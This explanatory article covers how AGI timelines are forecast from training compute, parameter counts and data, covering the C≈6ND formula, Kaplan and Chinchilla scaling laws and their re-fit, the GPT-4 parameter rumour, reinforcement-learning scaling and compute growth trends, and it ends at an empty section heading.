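# Forecasting AGI Timelines from Parameter Counts, Compute and Training Data

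## How a forecast from compute, parameters and data is built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work. People forecast its arrival by surveying experts, reading prediction markets or extrapolating trends. Many extrapolations start from the inputs to AI training: the size of the model, the amount of text it learns from and, above all, the amount of arithmetic that training takes. The forecaster measures how fast an input is growing, assumes how much of it would be enough for AGI, and calculates when it will reach that amount.

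Forecasting AGI from compute predates today's language models. According to the *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a group that regularly publishes AI forecasts, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg pioneered the approach by estimating how many operations per second the human brain performs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, asked instead how much computation training AGI would take in total. Several later models use her structure with different numbers.

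### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model is a neural network that predicts each next token in a text, where a token is about three quarters of an English word. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training.

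A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and training compute, C, is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second, so a slow cluster running for a year can deliver the same training compute as a fast one running for a month.

For ordinary language models a short approximation ties the three quantities together:

C ≈ 6ND

The formula goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The six has a simple origin, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter ought to change, costs about twice as much, so 4 more.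 GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues list 3.14 × 10²³ because they start from the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. They leave out attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a passage to one another, because it typically took less than 10% of the compute in the models they compared. That share grows with the length of the passages, so leaving it out causes a larger error for models trained on very long texts.

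N must count only the parameters used to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a small part of the network, so *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only the active parameters. It estimates that Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 17 trillion tokens. Using all 400 billion in the formula would give a figure about thirty times too high. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains the model using rewards for its attempts at tasks, needs a different multiplier because the model must first generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts that stage at 8 FLOP per parameter per generated token, or 10 when a second copy of the model serves as a reference.

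A small model can use as much training compute as a much larger one if it trains on enough data. Qwen3-1.7B, an open model, has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, but it trained on 36 trillion tokens, and *UberWeb* puts its training compute at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's. A trend line through parameter counts would place Qwen3-1.7B far behind GPT-3 despite their similar training compute, which is one reason to extrapolate compute instead.

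A forecast based on training compute alone misses part of AI progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Forecasters call this algorithmic progress and account for it with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since a base year. If a company uses ten times the compute of the base year, and its new methods need only a third as much compute for a given result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. The AI Futures Project points out that nobody can measure the efficiency gain without first choosing a measure of capability. Its forecasters add that the idea of training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

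### The recipe and its arithmetic

Once the inputs have units, the forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure how fast the input grows each year.
2. Assume a compute requirement, meaning the training compute that would be enough for AGI with the algorithms of a stated year.
3. Divide the gap between the present amount and the requirement by the growth rate.
4. Put a probability distribution on both the requirement and the growth rate, so that the result is a spread of dates.

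Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blogger's retrospective on Cotra's report, describes the step that produces a date as "a matter of simple division". Division works because exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The natural unit on that scale is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten.

years = gap in OOM ÷ growth in OOM per year

Growth in OOM per year is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Growth of 10x a year is 1 OOM a year, and growth of 3.6x is 0.56. A doubling time first has to be converted to a yearly growth factor. For example, an input that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5x a year, or 0.40 OOM.

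This example assumes a gap of 12 OOM, which is only illustrative because nobody has measured the distance to AGI. Starting from GPT-3, that gap would put the requirement near 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The example uses two growth rates for effective compute that Astral Codex Ten contrasts. Cotra and her successor Tom Davidson expected 3.6x a year, while later data from the research organisation Epoch AI imply 10.7x. The table also shows the results if the gap is 3 OOM (a factor of a thousand) smaller or larger.

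| Gap to the requirement | Years at 3.6x a year | Years at 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 OOM | 16.2 | 8.7 |
| 12 OOM | 21.6 | 11.7 |
| 15 OOM | 27.0 | 14.6 |

So a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by 5.4 years if growth is 3.6x a year and by 2.9 years if it is 10.7x, however far away the target is. The effect of an error in the growth rate is proportional to the distance left. Assuming 3.6x when the true rate is 10.7x adds 9.9 years to the forecast if the target is 12 orders of magnitude away, but only 2.5 years if it is 3 orders of magnitude away.

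Commentators disagree about which of the two errors matters more. Astral Codex Ten argues that, over a gap of 12 OOM, Cotra's choice among her more plausible requirements made little difference, and that the forecast failed because of her growth rate for algorithmic progress. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, objects that estimating the requirement is the hard part. If the requirement can vary by only 3 OOM either way, the growth rate matters more. But the central values of Cotra's candidate requirements range from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Crossing those 13 OOM takes 23 years at the slower rate and almost 13 at the faster, so the requirement matters more if the whole range is possible.

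Another mistake, harder to notice, is to mix units. A requirement stated in terms of 2020 algorithms should be compared with growth in effective compute, which includes improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI's figure of 10.7x a year is, apart from rounding, the product of 3.6x growth in physical compute and a 3.0x gain in efficiency. (This 3.6x matches the earlier figure only by coincidence.) Dividing the 12 OOM by the growth in physical compute alone would give 21.6 years, when the consistent answer is 11.7.

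The fourth step is easy to do incompletely. According to Epoch AI, Cotra spread her probability over several comparisons with biology and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, complained that she still treated core variables, such as the fall in compute prices, as single fixed values, which made the model overconfident. In the table, for example, fixing the rate at 3.6x gives a range of 16.2 to 27.0 years for the 3-OOM band, which looks wide but excludes every entry in the other column.

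### What the forecaster has to assume

Dividing the gap by one growth rate assumes that the rate holds until the gap closes. If the rate changes, the forecaster has to add up the growth year by year. For example, growth of 10.7x a year for five years and 3.6x a year after that would cross 12 OOM in about 17.3 years. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown like this because chip production, investment, recruitment and energy all have limits, and Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest country's GDP. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, slower than during a surge in 2023. That series covers the whole industry's purchases rather than one model's training run, so it bears on the forecast only indirectly, as a sign of what the chip supply can support.

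The forecast also depends on more input continuing to produce more capability. The evidence for this is good when capability is measured by loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, which is the quantity researchers measure most directly. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to predict loss from parameters, tokens or compute, have held over several orders of magnitude. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, call the relationship between such measures and general intelligence unclear. Forecasters therefore can't tell from a smooth loss curve which point on it corresponds to AGI.

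The requirement also has to be finite, and the forecaster has to know it to within some range. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and longtime critic of the language-model approach, holds that models which generate text token by token cannot reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, the requirement for such models is infinite, and no rate of growth will reach it. Forecasters who don't use the brain as their reference point face the same problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had set their requirement by the length of coding task that AI can complete, and they concede that it is unclear whether any finite task length corresponds to full automation of coding.

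Finally, the forecast assumes that nothing else runs short before compute does. Under the formula C ≈ 6ND, if the supply of useful text stopped growing, a hundredfold increase in compute would have to go into a model a hundred times larger or into training on the same text repeatedly. According to Epoch AI, Cotra treats compute as the bottleneck partly because many algorithms that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute to run them on. Compute is also easy to measure, whereas data and algorithms lack standard units. That makes compute convenient for forecasters, but it isn't evidence that compute is the bottleneck. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project puts his own median for the automation of coding at mid-2032, later than the late 2030 given by his group's model, partly because the model leaves out data shortages.

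These forecasts also depend on politics. Cotra asked when a developer could obtain the necessary compute, not when a developer would choose to use it or a government would allow it. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has explicitly stated that its dates hold only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

### Which milestone the date belongs to

Forecasts of "AGI" often refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Cotra forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder. The dates in the table below come from Cotra's report, the 2023 AI Impacts survey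 as Sarma and colleagues report it, and two AI Futures Project updates, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Milestone | Threshold | One forecast of it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median, April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI | Likely during 2027 (November 2026) |
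| Transformative AI | Effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution | About 2050 (Cotra's median, 2020) |
| HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 (survey median, 2023) |
| Full automation of labour | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 (same survey) |

Kokotajlo's forecast of 2028 and the survey's forecast of 2047 are compatible, because an AI that replaces programmers inside one company may still be unable to do most other jobs. The table also mixes forecasts made years apart. Of the two AI Futures milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher is harder but has the earlier date, only because its forecasters had seen seven more months of evidence.

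In the last two rows, the researchers' medians differ by 69 years, even though a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to fill every occupation. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the wording of the question. Definitions also vary between and within documents. Sarma and colleagues define HLMI in their summary as machines that outperform humans at every task, but a chapter later as systems that carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower standard.

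Even with a fixed definition, a capability can exist in a laboratory years before it spreads through the economy. According to the same review, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. A forecast from compute estimates the year in which a developer could first afford the training run, which comes before either of these events.

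## Parameter counts and scaling laws

The simplest extrapolation uses model size alone. It treats a network's parameters, which set how strongly one unit influences another, as equivalent to synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses, though some estimates are several times higher. If the equivalence holds, AGI should arrive when a model has about that many parameters, and a forecaster can estimate the date by extending the trend in model size.

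The date depends on which models are used to set the trend. OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019 and GPT-3, with 175 billion, in May 2020. At that rate, about 1.65 OOM a year, parameter counts would have passed 100 trillion in early 2022. The largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) had 530 billion at that time, which *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) gives as just over three times GPT-3's size after two years. At that slower rate, 0.24 OOM a year, parameter counts would pass 100 trillion in about 2031.

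### Why a parameter is not a synapse

Nobody knows how many parameters one synapse is worth, and the answer could be more or less than one. A parameter's value stays fixed after training, while a synapse's strength changes with recent activity, within milliseconds, and with learning, over hours or years. The timing of the signals that cross a synapse also matters. A language model applies the same parameters to every token in a passage, whereas a synapse connects only two cells.

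Even an exact conversion from synapses to parameters would not account for training. A network with 10¹⁴ random parameters produces gibberish, so the forecaster also has to specify how much text the model learns from. Training such a network on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind researchers used in 2022, it would take 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If compute grows 3.6x a year, it would take almost seven years to rise from the first figure to the second. Forecasters who start from the brain therefore usually estimate its computation in FLOP instead of using its synapse count.

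### The rumour about GPT-4

The figure of 100 trillion parameters also circulated as a rumour about GPT-4. Andrew Feldman, head of the chip maker Cerebras, told Wired that, from talking to OpenAI, he expected GPT-4 to have about that many parameters and to be several years away. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contradicted him in a later question-and-answer session, but the claim kept spreading. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, a newsletter article, the writer took responsibility for making it go viral. Two images showing a small GPT-3 beside a gigantic GPT-4 drew a combined 5 million views on Twitter. In January 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, Altman called the numbers "complete bullshit", and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever posted a parody of the chart.

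OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later without giving its parameter count, which it had never withheld before, according to The Decoder. The news site Semafor put the count at one trillion, about six times GPT-3's. If Semafor was right, the rumoured figure was 100 times too high. A forecaster who believed the rumour would have concluded in 2023 that models had as many parameters as the brain has synapses. By Semafor's estimate, they had covered just over a quarter of the distance from GPT-3 to that number on a logarithmic scale.

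### How researchers fit a scaling law

Scaling laws replaced guesses about model size with measurements of loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats, and a loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%. No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because the preceding text doesn't always determine the next word.

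Researchers build a scaling law in these steps:

1. Fix the recipe, meaning the architecture, the mix of text and the way of cutting text into tokens.
2. Train dozens or hundreds of small models with different numbers of parameters and tokens.
3. Record the final loss of each.
4. Choose a formula and search for the constants that bring it closest to the recorded losses.
5. Predict the loss of larger models left out of the fit, and compare the prediction with the measurement.
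6. Put the size and token count of a planned run into the formula.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, gives the basic formula:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the floor that loss approaches as C grows, where C can stand for compute, parameters or tokens. The loss above this floor falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope −α. Because α is small for language models, even multiplying compute by a large factor reduces the loss only modestly.

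The search for a scaling law's constants can get stuck on a set that fits better than similar sets but isn't the best overall. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, which is to start the search from every point on a grid (4,500 points in the standard setup) and keep the best result. The paper is about the Rashomon effect, in which quite different models fit the same data almost equally well. This is a serious problem for forecasters because sets of constants that give similar predictions for small AI models can give different predictions for large ones.

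### From Kaplan's law to Chinchilla

In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reported how loss changed with scale in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When only model size limited performance, doubling it cut the loss by about 5%. When compute was split optimally between model size and data, ten times more compute cut the loss by about 11%. The network's proportions, such as its depth relative to its width, had little effect on the loss.

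"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended spending extra compute mostly on model size. The optimal number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute, so ten times more compute called for a model 5.4 times larger but only 1.9 times more text. Developers followed this advice with GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's Gopher, which had between 175 and 280 billion parameters and were each trained on 300 billion tokens.

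Kaplan and colleagues knew that their law had to fail somewhere, because their formulas allowed the loss to fall toward zero. They also found that two of their equations contradicted each other beyond about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, where training data would grow too slowly to achieve the loss that the compute law predicted. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, though their estimate was uncertain by about a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP a few months later. Within two years, Gopher used 5.8 × 10²³, about two-thirds of the compute at which they expected the law to break down.

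Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, then trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters and normally falls as training proceeds. Kaplan's group used the same learning rate schedule for every run and estimated the losses of shorter runs from measurements partway through longer ones, when the rate was still high. A run scheduled to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. Kaplan's group also relied on smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

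*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan's group left embeddings (the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers) out of its parameter counts, while DeepMind included them. In a network 8 layers deep and 512 units wide, Kaplan's formula gives 25 million parameters, and the table for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens adds another 26 million. In a model of GPT-3's size, the table makes up less than 1% of the total. Leaving it out lowers the counts for small models by a much larger fraction than the counts for large ones, which changes the slope of any trend fitted to both.

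The DeepMind formula has a floor and separate terms for size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor of that kind of text. The size term, A/N^α, is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Minimising the sum for a fixed compute budget C = 6ND gives the best split between parameters and data, in which N grows as C^a with a = β/(α + β). If α and β are about equal, a is about one half. DeepMind estimated a in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, while Kaplan's estimate was 0.73.

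To test the advice, DeepMind trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

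Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in 4. In March 2022 it also passed 63.4%, the average forecast by 73 competitive forecasters for the best MMLU score in June 2023. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison with Gopher. They had only two comparable runs at that scale, and Chinchilla also used a different optimiser and a slightly different tokeniser. It was also more likely to have seen some test material already, because it was trained on over four times as much text. Still, Chinchilla got better results on most tasks with a quarter of the parameters, which was strong evidence against using parameter counts to measure progress.

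### The re-fit, and a worked prediction

Researchers have kept Chinchilla's formula but revised its original constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants matched these points badly, for two reasons. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Its fitting software had also stopped searching too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed the second mistake.

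| Constant | DeepMind, unrounded | Re-fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The early stop also explains why DeepMind reported such a narrow confidence interval for *a*, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original constants imply that training on about 70 tokens per parameter makes the best use of compute, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 20. The re-fitted constants imply about 20, which matches Chinchilla's ratio and DeepMind's other two methods, so only the original constants were wrong and DeepMind's advice still holds.

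The table below applies the re-fitted constants to three real models and two hypothetical ones. The hypothetical models each use 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of compute. One has the rumoured size of GPT-4 and is trained on as much text as GPT-3, and the other follows the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
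| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Rumoured size | 100 trillion | 300 billion | 0.007 | 0.132 | 1.956 |
| Balanced | 1.2 trillion | 24 trillion | 0.030 | 0.026 | 1.874 |

For GPT-3, the sum is 1.817 + 0.059 + 0.132. This is the loss the formula gives for a model of that size trained on that many tokens with DeepMind's recipe. It can't be compared directly with GPT-3's measured loss, because OpenAI used different text and a different tokeniser.

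More than two thirds of GPT-3's avoidable loss comes from the data term, which extra parameters can't reduce. Making the model 571 times larger lowers the predicted loss by only 0.053 nats. Balancing the same compute between parameters and data lowers it by 0.135 nats, with a model about eighty times smaller than the rumoured one. Both hypothetical models lie far outside the range of the fit, so the exact values are not very reliable, but the ranking follows from the form of the equation.

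Changing the constants can change a prediction as much as changing the model. DeepMind's unrounded constants give predictions of 1.977 for GPT-3 and 1.921 for Chinchilla, which are 0.032 and 0.053 lower than the re-fitted formula's predictions in the table. The re-fitted predictions for the two models differ by only 0.035, so predictions made with different constants can't sensibly be compared.

### What this did to size as a forecasting variable

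Between 2020 and 2022, the recommended model size for a given compute budget fell about tenfold. Kaplan's published formula gives roughly 500 to 800 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, depending on the batch size, while DeepMind's estimates ranged from 40 to 70 billion. A forecaster who extended the 2020 trend in parameter counts was assuming that researchers would keep following a policy they soon abandoned.

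Developers made models smaller still to reduce running costs. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a smaller model takes less compute to run. Under the re-fitted formula, a 35-billion-parameter model would match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute, but generating each token would take half as much, so the smaller model would use less compute overall after about 2.5 trillion generated tokens. A popular model can generate more than that, so 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for a developer who ignores the compute needed to run the model after training. Qwen3-1.7B, the small open model trained on 36 trillion tokens, is an extreme case, at about 21,000 tokens per parameter.

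Mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models, then split size into two numbers: a total count that determines how much memory the model needs, and an active count that determines the compute per token. Hoffmann and colleagues already mention one such model with 1.7 trillion parameters in total, about ten times as many as GPT-3. The French company Mistral now uses the design for its largest models:

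| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 675 billion | 41 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion |

The counts for Large 3 come from Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), and those for Large 4 come from the company's documentation, as quoted in Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas para rivalizar com EUA* (2026). The total grew by 56% and the active count by 20% in about ten months. At these rates, the total would reach 100 trillion parameters in 2035 and the active count would do so in the early 2060s. Two models are too few to establish a trend, so neither date is a serious forecast, but the choice of count moves the date by more than 25 years. Large 4 has fewer active parameters than Chinchilla and less than a third as many as GPT-3.

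Data on parameter counts are also becoming scarce. Leading closed developers rarely publish them, so anyone extending the trend has to rely on open models, leaks and estimates. According to The Decoder, Altman said that counts might keep growing but that the focus should be on capability. He had an obvious interest in saying so after declining to publish GPT-4's count, but Chinchilla's results were already an independent reason to agree with him.

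### How far a loss prediction reaches

A scaling law holds for the training setup that produced it. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers typically keep the architecture and training data constant while they vary the parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D). Changing the training data can change the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which higher-quality data favoured fewer tokens per parameter. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a description of the training runs it was fitted to, not as a universal theorem.

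Recent tests measure how accurately scaling laws predict results beyond the runs used to fit them. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to language models with 14 and 30 million parameters and applied it to models with 60 to 600 million. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on Farseer, a public collection of runs, once with a full grid of model sizes and token counts and once with a sparse, L-shaped selection. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to 136 combinations of model size and compute, then trained five larger models on the same kind of collision data.

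| Test | Error within the fitted range | Error beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, models 2 to 20 times larger | about 5% | about 8% |
| *Skaling*, full grid, farthest runs | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| *Skaling*, sparse selection, farthest runs | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| *Predict before you train*, up to 113 times more compute | not comparable | at most 0.7% |

The physics result is by far the best of these, but it is weak evidence about text. For language models, the error grows with extrapolation distance, and it grows much faster when the fit uses few runs. *Skaling* proposes its own formula, which roughly halves the error inside the full grid. But at the farthest runs the formula's error is 2.3%, hardly better than Chinchilla's, so a closer fit to the available runs is only weak evidence that a formula will predict distant runs well.

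Leaving out the loss floor causes larger errors. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) found that a power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for a model with 12 billion parameters, an error about fourteen times the predicted difference in loss between GPT-3 and Chinchilla. The fitting method can also introduce errors. DeepMind's second method, probably the most widely used, is to train models of several sizes with the same amount of compute, fit a parabola to their losses and take the lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that this produces systematic biases because a parabola only approximates the true curve.

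Public evidence supports the view that scaling laws still hold, but it comes from modest scales. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that, with rigorous tuning, the laws appear even in models with a few million parameters, and advises care in extrapolating from them. Nobody outside the leading companies can check whether their largest runs still follow the same curves, because those companies keep the model sizes, token counts and losses private.

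A developer planning a larger training run can therefore use a scaling law as intended, to predict the run's loss, if the recipe and the kind of text stay the same. The prediction can reasonably extend to ten or a hundred times more compute than the fitted runs used, if those runs are closely spaced and the formula includes a minimum loss.

A scaling law contains no variable for time, so forecasting a date for AGI also requires a separate forecast of compute. Small errors in the target loss also cause large errors in the estimate of the compute needed to reach it. Under the re-fitted formula, ten times more compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. At Chinchilla's scale, a 1% error in the target loss changes the required compute by a factor of about 2. At 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, where the loss is closer to the floor, the same error changes it by a factor of almost 10, which is nearly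 two years of growth at 3.6x a year. The standard error of the floor alone, 0.03 nats, is more than 1% of the target loss.

Forecasters also can't infer a model's abilities directly from its predicted loss. The formula predicts a loss for Chinchilla only 0.026 nats, or 1.3%, lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. Loss is an average over every token, including the easy ones, so a small change in the average can hide a large change on the tokens that matter for a task. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might conceal what look like qualitative changes in capability.

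### Reinforcement learning and time spent thinking

The laws above describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much compute as pre-training for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3.

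They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which can't exceed 100%. An S-shaped curve fitted it better than a power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (These A and B are unrelated to the constants in the Chinchilla formula.) If B is 2, close to the value for the paper's recommended recipe in one comparison, a run with three times C_mid achieves 90% of the possible gain and a run with ten times C_mid achieves 99%, so more compute with the same recipe adds almost nothing after that.

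The curve predicted well over short extrapolations. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to a run on mathematics problems up to 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), then continued the run to 100,000, and the results closely followed the prediction. With a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and continued to 45,000. These extrapolations extend compute by factors of two and about three, much less than the best pre-training tests. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve predicts success on problems of the same kind.

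Some changes to the training recipe moved the model's performance ceiling, while others mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a larger difference than the variation of about 0.02 between repeated runs of a single recipe. Letting the model write longer chains of reasoning also raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress. A flattening curve is therefore evidence about one recipe rather than about a limit on AI, since another recipe may have a higher ceiling.

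Model size and pre-training still matter during reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues' larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also found that larger models learned more efficiently, across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It used the smaller models to estimate how fast the largest would learn. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that models with lower pre-training loss performed better after reinforcement learning, and that this relationship became more regular as reinforcement-learning compute increased. Pre-training laws can therefore still help somewhat, if indirectly, to forecast what the finished model can do.

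Longer-range predictions exist only for simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted results at up to a hundred times more compute, but for programs that play two video games. Even there, the best model size did not always grow with compute, and the average game score followed a much less regular curve than Elo, a rating of relative skill. According to the paper, reinforcement learning still lacks a guiding principle for predictable scaling.

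None of these formulas includes the compute a trained model uses to answer a question. A model can use more compute by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, while N, D and the training compute stay the same. Two users of the same model can therefore get different performance, and a forecast based on parameters or pre-training loss does not account for the difference.

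## Growth of training compute and what limits it

Epoch AI fitted trends to the training compute of models released between 2010 and May 2024. Among models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out, compute grew 5.3x a year over the whole period, but growth slowed to about 4.2x a year after 2018 (90% confidence interval 3.6x to 4.9x). Compute for notable language models grew faster, at 9.5x a year from 2017, because they started small and were catching up with the largest systems of other kinds. From mid-2020, compute for the largest language models grew about 5x a year. Epoch AI recommends 4x to 5x a year as a summary of these trends.

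The 4.2x figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the estimated growth rate after 2018 to 3.3x a year. At that rate, crossing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude would take 23 years instead of 19.

Epoch AI tested the summary figure by extending the line from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, to two later models. The last row of the table adds xAI's Grok 4, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

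| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Extended from GPT-3 at 4x a year | At 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

All three estimates fall between the two lines. The first two rows are a weak test, because the data behind the growth rates included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have found rates between 3.2x and 6.9x a year, depending on the set of models, and would have predicted anything from 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, a wide range that includes GPT-4's estimated compute.

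### How researchers estimate undisclosed runs

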